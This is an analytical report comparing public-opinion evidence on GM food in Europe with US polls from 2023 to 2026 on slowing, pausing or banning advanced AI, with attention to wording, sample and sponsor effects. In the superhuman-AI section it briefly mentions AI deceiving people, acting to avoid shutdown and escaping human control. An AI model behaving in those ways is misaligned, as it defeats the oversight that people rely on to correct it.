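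Focus group participants used much the same arguments in all five countries, and these changed little during the year, even in Britain and France, where the public dispute grew much fiercer. Yet polls found twice as much support for GM food in Spain as in France. Both findings can be right, because focus groups show which arguments people find persuasive, while surveys measure how many people are persuaded. A Spaniard and a French person with the same doubts could still give an interviewer opposite answers.

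Marris and colleagues conclude that the strength of a controversy depends less on how many people hold negative opinions than on how many are willing and able to act and whether organised groups support them. This fits Bernauer and Meins' account of the moratorium, in which campaigners turned public unease into political pressure.

### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government, which had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially, sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?". Its six regional meetings were meant to encourage people to organise their own. McCarthy (2003), in *GM crops?*, counted 20,000 people at 675 meetings. Anyone could also fill in a feedback form, on paper or online, and 36,557 people did.

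Responses on the forms were overwhelmingly negative. According to the official report, reproduced by the campaign group GMWatch in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. While 8% were happy to eat GM food, 86% were not.

McCarthy reported that the biotechnology companies' trade body claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, but that Malcolm Grant, the debate's chairman, rejected this. The organisers had checked a random sample of 200 forms for copied answers and found only three people who had sent in the same list of questions. This is good evidence against mass copying, but it does not rule out campaigners encouraging their supporters to take part in their own words.

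The organisers had also expected the meetings to attract people with strong views, so they recruited ten separate groups of people with little involvement in the issue. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members researched the subject in between. They too opposed early commercial growing, but they were less certain and favoured delaying the technology over abandoning it, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Over the two weeks they became more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks. The official report used these groups to argue that the wider public did not have entirely different values from the activists, though ten small groups were too few to settle the question. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed the claim in a letter to *Nature*, and the organisers then put less weight on it.

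### A survey to check the debate

A team of independent evaluators, including Nick Pidgeon of the University of East Anglia, had a better check on the debate, a survey of people who had not volunteered to discuss GM crops. The university commissioned MORI, a polling company, to interview 1,363 people at home in England, Scotland and Wales between July and September 2003, just after the debate. MORI used a quota sample, with a margin of error of at least 2.7 points. Its report, *GM Food*, found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. A majority, 56%, said they had mixed feelings. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compares the survey with the debate.

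Several questions were similar enough to those on the feedback forms for a rough comparison.

| Opinion | Feedback forms | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| Confident about how GM crops or food are regulated | 7% | 19% |
| Happy to eat GM food (forms) or finds it acceptable (survey) | 8% | 27% |

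The two groups nearly agreed about the unknown risks. They differed most over benefits, which most people who sent in forms rejected and many of those in the survey accepted. The debate therefore showed fairly accurately what worried the British but greatly exaggerated how many had made up their minds against GM crops. The evaluators also concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested. Their leader, Tom Horlick-Jones of Cardiff University, still called the debate "an enormously important experiment" in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

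Using the same wording each time, MORI found 56% opposed to GM food in February 2003, 46% in June and 36% later that summer. Support hardly changed, while the share who neither supported nor opposed GM food grew. The 20-point fall in opposition is too large to be due to chance, but the questionnaire may explain part of it, because in the last survey MORI asked people how important 25 issues were to them before asking about GM food.

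The ratings of those 25 issues show how much GM food mattered to people, which the Eurobarometer rounds did not measure. Only 21% of people said GM food was very important to them, compared with 26% for radiation from mobile phones, 28% for climate change and 53% for radioactive waste.

### Why meetings misjudge the public

People who go to a meeting or send in a form have selected themselves, and those with strong feelings are more likely to take part. Suppose a share *p* of the public holds some view and these people are *k* times as likely as others to take part. Their share of the participants is then *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*). In MORI's survey, 40% found GM food unacceptable. If the same people would have said on a form that they were not happy to eat it, they would have to be about nine times as likely as others to send one in for their share to reach 86%.

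The forms came from fewer than one in a thousand British adults. Responses from about 17 in every 10,000 people who found GM food unacceptable, and 2 in every 10,000 of the rest, would have been enough to produce the result. A few active local groups could account for this ninefold difference in participation.

As with quota samples, neither a large number of participants nor a resemblance to the census corrects for self-selection. Women sent in 54% of the forms, close to their 51% share of the population, but people who had already been to a meeting about GM issues sent in 28%, and they must have been a far smaller share of the public. The organisers replied that these people had answered much like everyone else who sent in a form. But the newcomers had also chosen to give up an evening to discuss GM crops, so the similarity is little evidence of what people who stayed at home thought.

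### Bidding for GM food

Economists distrust surveys for a different reason, which is that respondents don't spend any money when they answer. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004), in *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, had 97 French consumers bid for food with their own money. The sample matched the French population on the main demographic characteristics. Participants bid for products that differed only in whether they contained GM ingredients, so the difference between a person's bids measured how much the ingredients mattered to them.

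In auctions of this kind, the price a buyer pays does not depend on the buyer's own bid. For instance, the highest bidder may pay the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the food is worth to you risks losing it at a price you would have paid, and bidding more risks paying too much, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what it is worth to you.

| Response to GM products | Share of participants |
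|---|---|
| Would not buy them | 35% |
| Would buy them if they were cheap enough | 42% |
| Indifferent, or preferred them | 23% |

Noussair and colleagues contrast these results with surveys that found overwhelming opposition, since 65% of participants were willing to buy GM food at some price. But the 42% who wanted a discount evidently thought GM food was worse. Adding the 35% who refused it, 77% of participants valued it less than ordinary food. In the 1999 Eurobarometer, about 65% of French people with a decided view opposed GM food. Both the experiment and the poll indicate that most French people would rather not have it. The auction also shows that for many of them the dislike was mild enough for a lower price to overcome it. With only 97 participants, the margin of error on the share who refused is about 9.5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 45%.

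Even this experiment probably made people more careful than they are in a shop, because the organisers told them which products were GM. According to Just Food, the same economists found in a related experiment that most shoppers did not notice GM ingredients in an ordinary list on the packet.

### Checking answers against barcodes

Shops offer a more natural test, but Europeans seldom had the chance to buy food with GM ingredients because most supermarkets had stopped selling it. After the EU's labelling rules took effect in 2004, researchers on a project called CONSUMERCHOICE looked for labelled products in ten countries. *Do European Consumers Buy GM Foods?* (King's College London, 2008) describes how they used panels of households that scan the barcodes of everything they buy. In the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, they identified 781 panel members who had bought a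 GM-labelled product within a year and also answered a questionnaire. They compared these buyers with 2,059 members who had bought none.

| Do you buy food labelled as containing GM ingredients? | Had bought it | Had not bought it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21.5% | 22.9% |
| No | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| Don't know | 30.5% | 26.6% |

The two groups gave almost the same answers, so asking people whether they bought GM food was not a useful way to tell whether they had. Their opinions were similar too. Of those who had bought it, 72% called the use of gene technology in food production bad or very bad, and nobody called it good.

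The project's report concludes that Europeans buy GM food "when offered the opportunity" and that most do not actively avoid it. Only 30% of respondents said they were careful never to buy it, which gives the second conclusion some support. Some Europeans did buy GM food, but only 2% of the Spanish panel and 14% of the Czech panel had bought any labelled GM product. Most of these products were soya oil or margarine. In Poland the researchers could track only one product, a cooking oil, and shoppers who never bought it may have objected to GM food or just preferred another oil.

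The report also overstates how often people were wrong about their own shopping. It says that half of those who denied buying GM food had bought it, but the table gives 375 people out of 1,415, or about 27%. Even that is too high for shoppers in general, because the researchers deliberately included extra buyers. If people in the full panels answered the same way, only about 6% of those who said no had bought a labelled product.

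Buying a GM product without noticing the label does not necessarily mean accepting GM food. Nearly 60% of respondents said they did not know how to tell whether a product contained GM ingredients, and the notice was often in small print on the back. Some people did respond to labels on the front. A German retailer asked 317 customers why they had chosen products such as milk labelled "GM-free", and 20% gave the label as a strong reason.

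The project's partners included the biotechnology industry association EuropaBio and the European consumers' organisation BEUC. Its coordinator, Vivian Moses, also chaired CropGen, an industry-funded lobby group. The barcode data are still valuable, and Gaskell, of the Eurobarometer team, co-wrote the chapter on them. That chapter warns against using the Eurobarometer to justify policy "in the retail food market", but it does not claim that the polls were wrong about what people wanted from governments.

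### Voters and shoppers

Pollsters can reply that surveys and buying experiments measure different things. Charles Noussair, one of the experimenters, told Just Food that a survey captures people "in the role of a voter, not in the role of a consumer". A shopper chooses for one household, and a single bottle of oil makes no difference to what farmers plant, whereas a voter chooses a rule for everyone, including farmers who fear that pollen from a neighbour's GM crop will reach their own. Someone can buy the cheaper oil and still want the government to stop approving new GM crops without contradicting themselves, much as a driver can vote for higher fuel taxes.

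Marris and colleagues object more generally to treating purchases as people's "real" attitude, because someone who feels powerless may buy a product and still worry about it. The objection is fair, but some buying results should still count against the polls. If most people will not check a packet to avoid GM ingredients, a minister can reasonably doubt that many will change their vote over GM food.

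Evidence from shops and auctions shows only indirectly whether voters supported a moratorium. Someone who refuses GM food at any price might be satisfied with a reliable label. Noussair and colleagues see a gain from selling GM and GM-free products separately, which would let the 35% avoid GM food and the rest buy it at a discount. That is an argument for the labelling and traceability rules that the five governments demanded in 1999, and against a moratorium once those rules were in force. It leaves out people who would eat GM food but do not want the crops grown nearby, because the auctions offered no choice about where crops were grown.

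The feedback forms from "GM Nation?" included an open question about when growing GM crops would be acceptable. While 54% answered "never", which amounts to a permanent ban, 49% named a condition that had to be met first, such as more research or no risk of contaminating other crops, which is close to a moratorium. A few people evidently gave both answers. Neither figure represents the public, because the people who sent in forms had chosen to take part. The ten recruited groups, whose members had not volunteered for the debate, preferred waiting to a permanent ban.

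MORI's survey is the best guide to how many people shared the doubts behind that preference, but the 36% who opposed GM food are a poor estimate of support for a halt. Many of the 56% with mixed feelings could have favoured a pause until scientists knew more, since 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health. Others may have been willing to accept the crops under an independent regulator, which 79% wanted.

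## Polls on slowing or pausing AI, 2023 to 2026

In surveys since 2023, about two-thirds of Americans have said that AI is moving too fast, and similar shares have said that it should slow down or that companies should pause work on the most powerful systems. These results don't show a single majority with a single demand, because many people who think AI is moving too fast would let development continue under stricter rules. Only about half of voters want the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, and only about a fifth prefer a ban on more powerful AI to mandatory safety standards.

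### Is AI moving too fast?

At least five pollsters asked about the pace of AI in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked 6,594 people on online panels about "the current pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing". YouGov (2026) conducted three polls for *The Economist*, each of about 1,600 adult citizens. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result of a January Fox News poll. The newest figures are in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reports on the AP-NORC Center's interviews with 2,140 adults in late September. The center is a joint venture of the Associated Press and NORC, which asked Americans about hydrogen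 bomb tests in 1955.

The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

| Interviews in 2026 | Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, of those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| March | Blue Rose Research | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
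| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

YouGov's surveys show no sign that opinion changed on whether AI was moving too fast. Among people with a view, the share who thought so was 71%, then 74%, then 71% again. Among all respondents, the share fell 6 points within three weeks in May, a drop that chance would not easily produce, since each survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points. But the answers from early May add up to 100%, which suggests that the questionnaire offered no "not sure" option that time, and this may explain the drop.

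Pew's 63% is close to AP-NORC's result only because one in six people in Pew's sample were unsure. Among people with a view, the two polls differ by 10 points. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, which may have reminded some people of foreign competition, and 8% of its respondents thought development was too slow, compared with 2% of Pew's.

In all seven polls, a majority thought AI was moving too fast and very few people wanted it to go faster. This is strong evidence of unease, but it doesn't show what people want done. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. A pause in training the largest models might not help him much. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of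 adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but some of them may have been pleased, so the figure doesn't measure disapproval.

### Slower, but not stopped

In August 2023, 72% of voters said they preferred slowing down AI development, in a poll YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants more public oversight of AI. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by the consumer group Public Citizen, includes that figure and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down. In the same Ipsos poll, 76% felt that people needed to keep up with AI's advance, so at least 42% (66 + 76 − 100) must have agreed with both statements.

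CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Other pollsters presented slower development as the downside of something else. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, found in 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9% wanted development to go as quickly as possible even if that meant weaker rules. This shows strong support for rules and that most people would tolerate a slowdown, but someone could give the same answer while hoping the rules would cause no delay.

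In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that managed the risks of AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) interprets this as a call to go slow, which is reasonable because the alternative was rapid development. However, most AI companies would also describe their own approach as careful. The AI Policy Institute offered voters a similar choice in 2024, and 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution, according to TIME.

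### Support for a pause

The open letter of March 2023 proposed a six-month pause. Pollsters that spring found that many more Americans supported the pause than opposed it, and support was only slightly lower when they described the letter more neutrally. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it.

More recent questions have asked about a pause that lasts until a condition is met, rather than for six months. In a survey of 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025, respondents read that "some experts" had proposed temporarily pausing the development of AI systems that could "outperform humans at most tasks" "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives the full range of answers.

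| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 36.1% |
| Somewhat favour | 30.6% |
| Not sure | 16.9% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11.3% |
| Strongly oppose | 5.0% |

Altogether, 67% were in favour and 16% against, and strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by seven to one. Crediting the idea to experts may have raised support. The condition may have too, because people who mainly wanted regulation could support the pause as a way to get it.

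The newest poll on a pause, from September 2026, covered a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had announced about a week earlier. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The bill would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the senator's office. A voter who wanted only the pause could have supported the bill despite the ban or opposed it because of the ban, so the 68% is an uncertain guide to support for either policy alone.

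The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. In its summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the institute reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% therefore supported both, although developers cannot do both at once. Some may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. Others probably approved of anything that sounded cautious.

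Respondents seem to have approved of approaches readily. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 52% of those who work in AI supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in the same group, so at least a few must have supported both.

### Superhuman AI and conditional bans

The same survey described two kinds of AI before asking whether companies should develop them. Expert-level AI could work independently and perform as well as skilled professionals at many tasks. Superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at virtually every mental task. According to the description, many researchers believed that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description included both the "enormous benefits" that proponents expected and the "extreme risks" that critics warned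 of.

Sixty-four percent of adults wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI (30%) or to wait until they had confirmed that it was safe and controllable (about 34%). Only 16% were content with normal commercial development or wanted it faster. Opposition to expert-level AI was lower, at 56%, and only 17% wanted it never built.

The share who supported an immediate pause was also 64%, but the two results measure different opinions. The pause would have stopped work on advanced AI, while someone could reject superhuman AI and still be happy for companies to keep improving today's systems.

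Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more worried. Of those with high scores on a test of what AI can already do, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But people earned points on the test for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. The test therefore partly measured awareness of the dangers, which explains some of the link between knowledge and worry.

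*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) has newer results, from a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it, and 8% disagreed. Voters then had to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

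| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

At least 42% of voters (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. The institute concludes that voters were rejecting unregulated AI more than calling for a ban, and the figures support this. But the standards were attractive because they would have required safeguards to stop AI from escaping human control. According to the institute's account of the debate, supporters of regulation regard preventing such an escape as an unsolved problem. Voters who assumed that the safeguards would work had little reason to prefer a ban. If the question had mentioned that the problem was unsolved, some of the 66% might have chosen differently, especially as 82% wanted proof of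 control before anyone built AI smarter than humans.

### Acting with other countries

Pollsters have asked much less about international agreements. The closest question to one about a treaty is from Fox News (2026), which polled 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May. 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, and 49% wanted it to act independently. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. Coordinating with allies is easier to support than coordinating with "other countries", and neither question mentioned a halt.

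A treaty on one use of AI is more popular. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, had people judge arguments on both sides before asking about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that the ban would help enemies who ignored it. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments in favour convincing, and 74% then wanted the United States to work for the treaty. But a ban on one kind of weapon would affect almost no commercial AI development, so this result is weak evidence of support for a treaty to pause AI.

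These polls do not distinguish between a joint pause and a unilateral one, the distinction that mattered most in the polls on nuclear testing. In the late 1950s, most Americans supported stopping tests jointly but not alone. Verasight did not tell respondents whether China would join the pause. If they assumed that it would not, as Graham thinks Americans assumed about the Russians, then the 67% were willing to pause alone, and Americans are much more willing to pause AI unilaterally now than they were to stop nuclear tests unilaterally in 1958. If they imagined a worldwide pause, the result is close to the earlier support for a joint test ban.

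### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, 72% of voters wanted AI to slow down, and in 2026, 66% of all Americans did. The two polls also asked different questions, so the lower figure does not show that support has fallen. Verasight, Bryson Gillette and Data for Progress each asked about a different kind of pause, so their results cannot form a trend either. The questions that pollsters repeated were about worry, harm and regulation.

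| Repeated question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in your daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | – | 69% | 74% |
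| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | – | – | 56% | – | 63% | – |

The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Nearly all the growth in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT made AI widely familiar. Since then the share has stayed between 50% and 52%, even though AI has advanced greatly.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, then rose by 8. The share is therefore almost unchanged since 2023, although a comparison of only the last two years would suggest a sharp turn against AI. Among adults under 30, the rise was much larger, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

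Quinnipiac's figures also show a marked rise in the past year. Part of the rise could come from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion about harm in daily life fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm still rose from 54% to 62%. The 5-point rise in the share wanting more regulation is less certain, because it is barely larger than sampling error.

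Americans were therefore about as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2023, and more worried than in 2025. It is unknown whether support for a pause changed in the same way. The proposals have changed more clearly, from a voluntary six-month pause to a bill in Congress for a pause with no fixed end date.

### Party and age

Support for slowing or restricting AI crosses party lines, but the gap between the parties varies a good deal from one question to another.

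| Question in brief | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast, early May 2026 | YouGov | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| AI is moving too fast, 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AI is moving too fast, September 2026 | AP-NORC | 76% | – | 54% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, 2025 | Gallup | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Build no smarter-than-human AI without proof of control, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 84% | – | 83% |
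| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Data for Progress | 72% | 70% | 63% |
| Coordinate AI rules with other countries, May 2026 | Fox News | About 60% | 50% | About 40% |

The partisan gap on the pace of AI was 5 points in YouGov's survey at the end of May and 22 points in AP-NORC's four months later. Most of the difference between the surveys comes from Republicans' answers. Zaller's theory offers a possible explanation. President Trump was by then publicly resisting a slowdown, and Republicans who trust him may have followed. But the two pollsters worded their questions differently, and in the same month as AP-NORC's survey, Data for Progress found a gap of only 9 points on a bill from a senator who is unpopular with Republicans. Asking either question again would show whether Republican opinion has moved.

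Neither party has gained much from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI.

Age also matters, but in no consistent direction. At the end of May, 28% of people under 45 told YouGov that the pace of AI was about right, compared with 18% of older people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern about AI rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Yet in the Fox News poll of December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose careful development. That question set caution against staying ahead of China, and staying ahead may have mattered more to older voters. Even so, 54% of older voters in May wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, compared with 49% of voters under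 30.

### Outside the United States

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in many other countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), based on a survey of 32 countries, reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's impact on society was negative, 10% thought it was positive, and most thought it was mixed. Majorities expected AI to worsen online disinformation and the job market, and Americans were more pessimistic about both than people in most of the other countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

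Americans were more favourable than Europeans to GM food, the reverse of the pattern for AI. The United States led in both technologies, so leading an industry does not reliably make the public like it. Ipsos surveys people online, and in poorer countries its respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population, which may explain some of the excitement about AI there.

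These polls also measure mood, which is a weak guide to how many people elsewhere would support a pause. A nervous public might want a halt, or might want its own companies to catch up with American ones.

### Who paid for the polls

Campaign groups paid for several of the polls with the most direct questions about restricting AI. The AI Policy Institute says in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* that it teaches policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI, and its sister organisation lobbies for the same cause. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause two years before it paid for a survey about one. News organisations and research centres such as Pew and AP-NORC have more often asked about the pace of AI development and public concern about AI.

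Campaigners and other pollsters got similar results when they asked similar questions. Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll, found 67% in favour of a pause, compared with 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll and 68% in Data for Progress's. Gallup's partner had a professional interest in American competitiveness, yet their survey found one of the largest majorities for keeping safety rules even if that meant slower development. These results show little sign that campaigners inflated their figures, although the comparison on a pause rests on only three polls, each worded differently.

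The polls differ more in their methods than in their results. AP-NORC draws people at random for its panel, while the AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone could join. The institute reported a margin of error of 4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, wider than the 3.1 points given by the standard formula for a simple random sample. Bryson Gillette's reported margin of 2.2 points for 2,000 adults matches that formula, so it makes no allowance for weighting, which usually adds error.

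Sponsors probably have more influence on which questions people hear and how the answers are summarised. Public Citizen writes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but its evidence includes the Fox News poll in which eight in ten wanted careful development, and people who want AI developed carefully do not oppose its development. The AI Policy Institute was more forthcoming. It published both the result in which a ban lost by 66% to 21% and the one in which a ban beat no regulation, though the first result also suits a group that campaigns for mandatory standards.

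Independent comparisons can also overstate the agreement between polls. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, which is good evidence that the negative balance does not depend on a single pollster. But when Blue Rose Research asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. In the same research, 57% thought AI was moving too fast, so some of them must have been optimistic or undecided about its future.

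## How firm support for an AI pause is: wording, priorities and votes

Support for pausing AI falls only a little when pollsters mention the case against a pause, but a lot when they offer strict safety rules as an alternative. Hardly anyone names AI when asked for the country's most important problem, although about a third of Americans pick it from a list of issues that matter to their vote. Voters have also voted against data centres in dozens of local ballots, but mostly because of electricity bills, water use and pollution.

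### Hearing the other side

In April 2023, weeks after the open letter proposing a six-month pause, YouGov tested three versions of its question on separate groups of respondents. Support for a pause was 58% among those who read only the proposal and 61% among those who also read about the letter's backers. Adding a short statement of opposition made almost no difference, with 60% in support.

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, tried to make the question even more neutral. It polled 2,444 American adults that month through the online panel Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. Its question said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and it also gave the view of others who disagreed. The poll found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 24% were neutral or unsure.

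Rethink Priorities thinks its more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. But YouGov's third group had also read arguments from both sides, so the counter-argument alone cannot explain the nine-point gap. The samples and the answer options differed too. Among people who took a side, a solid majority supported the pause in both polls, with 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 74% in YouGov's third group.

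How a poll describes AI may matter more. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. The polls also differed in date, sample size and answer options. Rethink Priorities was not sure what caused the gap but suggested that Monmouth's description may have led people to imagine hostile machines. People who expected AI to do more good were especially likely to oppose a pause, so a change in AI's general reputation could affect support for a pause more than any argument about the pause itself.

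A newer experiment also suggests that good news about AI weakens support for restrictions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result afterwards. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its use. The experiment did not cover a pause, and neither it nor the 2023 polls exposed people to anything like the months of advertising that a serious proposal for one would probably provoke.

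### When there is another option

The largest wording effect comes from the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory safety standards than when it was no regulation. That difference is more than four times the gap between the Rethink Priorities and YouGov polls. Respondents also preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, a wider margin than the ban had over no regulation.

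Some voters who chose standards may also have found a ban acceptable. In 2024 the institute's own explanation, quoted in TIME, was that most people wanted a "third path" between stopping AI and leaving it alone, with development continuing under guardrails. The 2026 results fit that description well.

By contrast, a majority supported federal oversight in all eight of the institute's wordings. Five offered a choice between two approaches, and three asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal. Support varied by 19 points, from 59% for testing the most capable models for risks to national security to the 78% for standards over no regulation.

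### China, cost and enforcement

Competition with China is the counter-argument that pollsters have tested most often. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports that in an April survey a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll with a similar result, paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members have their own reasons to want limits on AI. Both polls concern rules under which American companies would keep working on AI. Stopping while Chinese companies carried on would be a bigger risk, and people might well answer differently if asked about that.

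An early experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments, including a nationalist one, about an AI arms race. It concluded that warning people about the dangers of such a race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". Polls on a pause have mostly left out the main trade-off.

No pollster or experimenter appears to have compared support for an American pause with support for one that China would join. In polls on nuclear testing, a halt had majority support only when other countries would join it. Two academic surveys come close to this comparison but don't make it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for bans by averaging people's agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with three statements. One proposed banning AI smarter than humans and did not mention other countries. The other two proposed global bans,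 one on the data centres needed to train such AI and one on making robots or AIs sentient. Someone who completely rejected the first statement (1) and fully accepted the two global bans (7 and 7) would score 5, the same as someone who mildly agreed (5) with all three.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces [the country's] national sovereignty". The question is a useful measure of general attitudes to cooperation, but a person could dislike giving up sovereignty and still prefer a joint pause to a unilateral one. A pollster could test that preference directly by asking random thirds of a sample about a pause by the United States alone, a pause that China also observed, and a pause with no mention of other countries. The third group would show what people assume about other countries when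 the question doesn't mention them, which is the main uncertainty in the existing polls.

When pollsters mention a downside, it is usually slower development. In Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026, 86% of 1,202 adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Slower development hurts AI companies more obviously than it hurts respondents, and many respondents would count it as a benefit. A harder question would mention lower economic growth or delayed medical treatments. Mentioning delayed treatments might lower support more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 57% expected AI to have a good effect on medical research, while only 19% expected it to be good for the economy.

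It is also uncertain whether support depends on who would enforce a pause. In one poll included in a 2023 comparison by the research group AI Impacts, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. Support was nine points lower than the 58% YouGov found for a six-month pause with no mention of the law, but the legally enforced pause also had no time limit. Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause hardly varied by party, whereas Democrats were more supportive than others of a federal agency to regulate AI. It suggests that some people may have imagined the companies pausing voluntarily.

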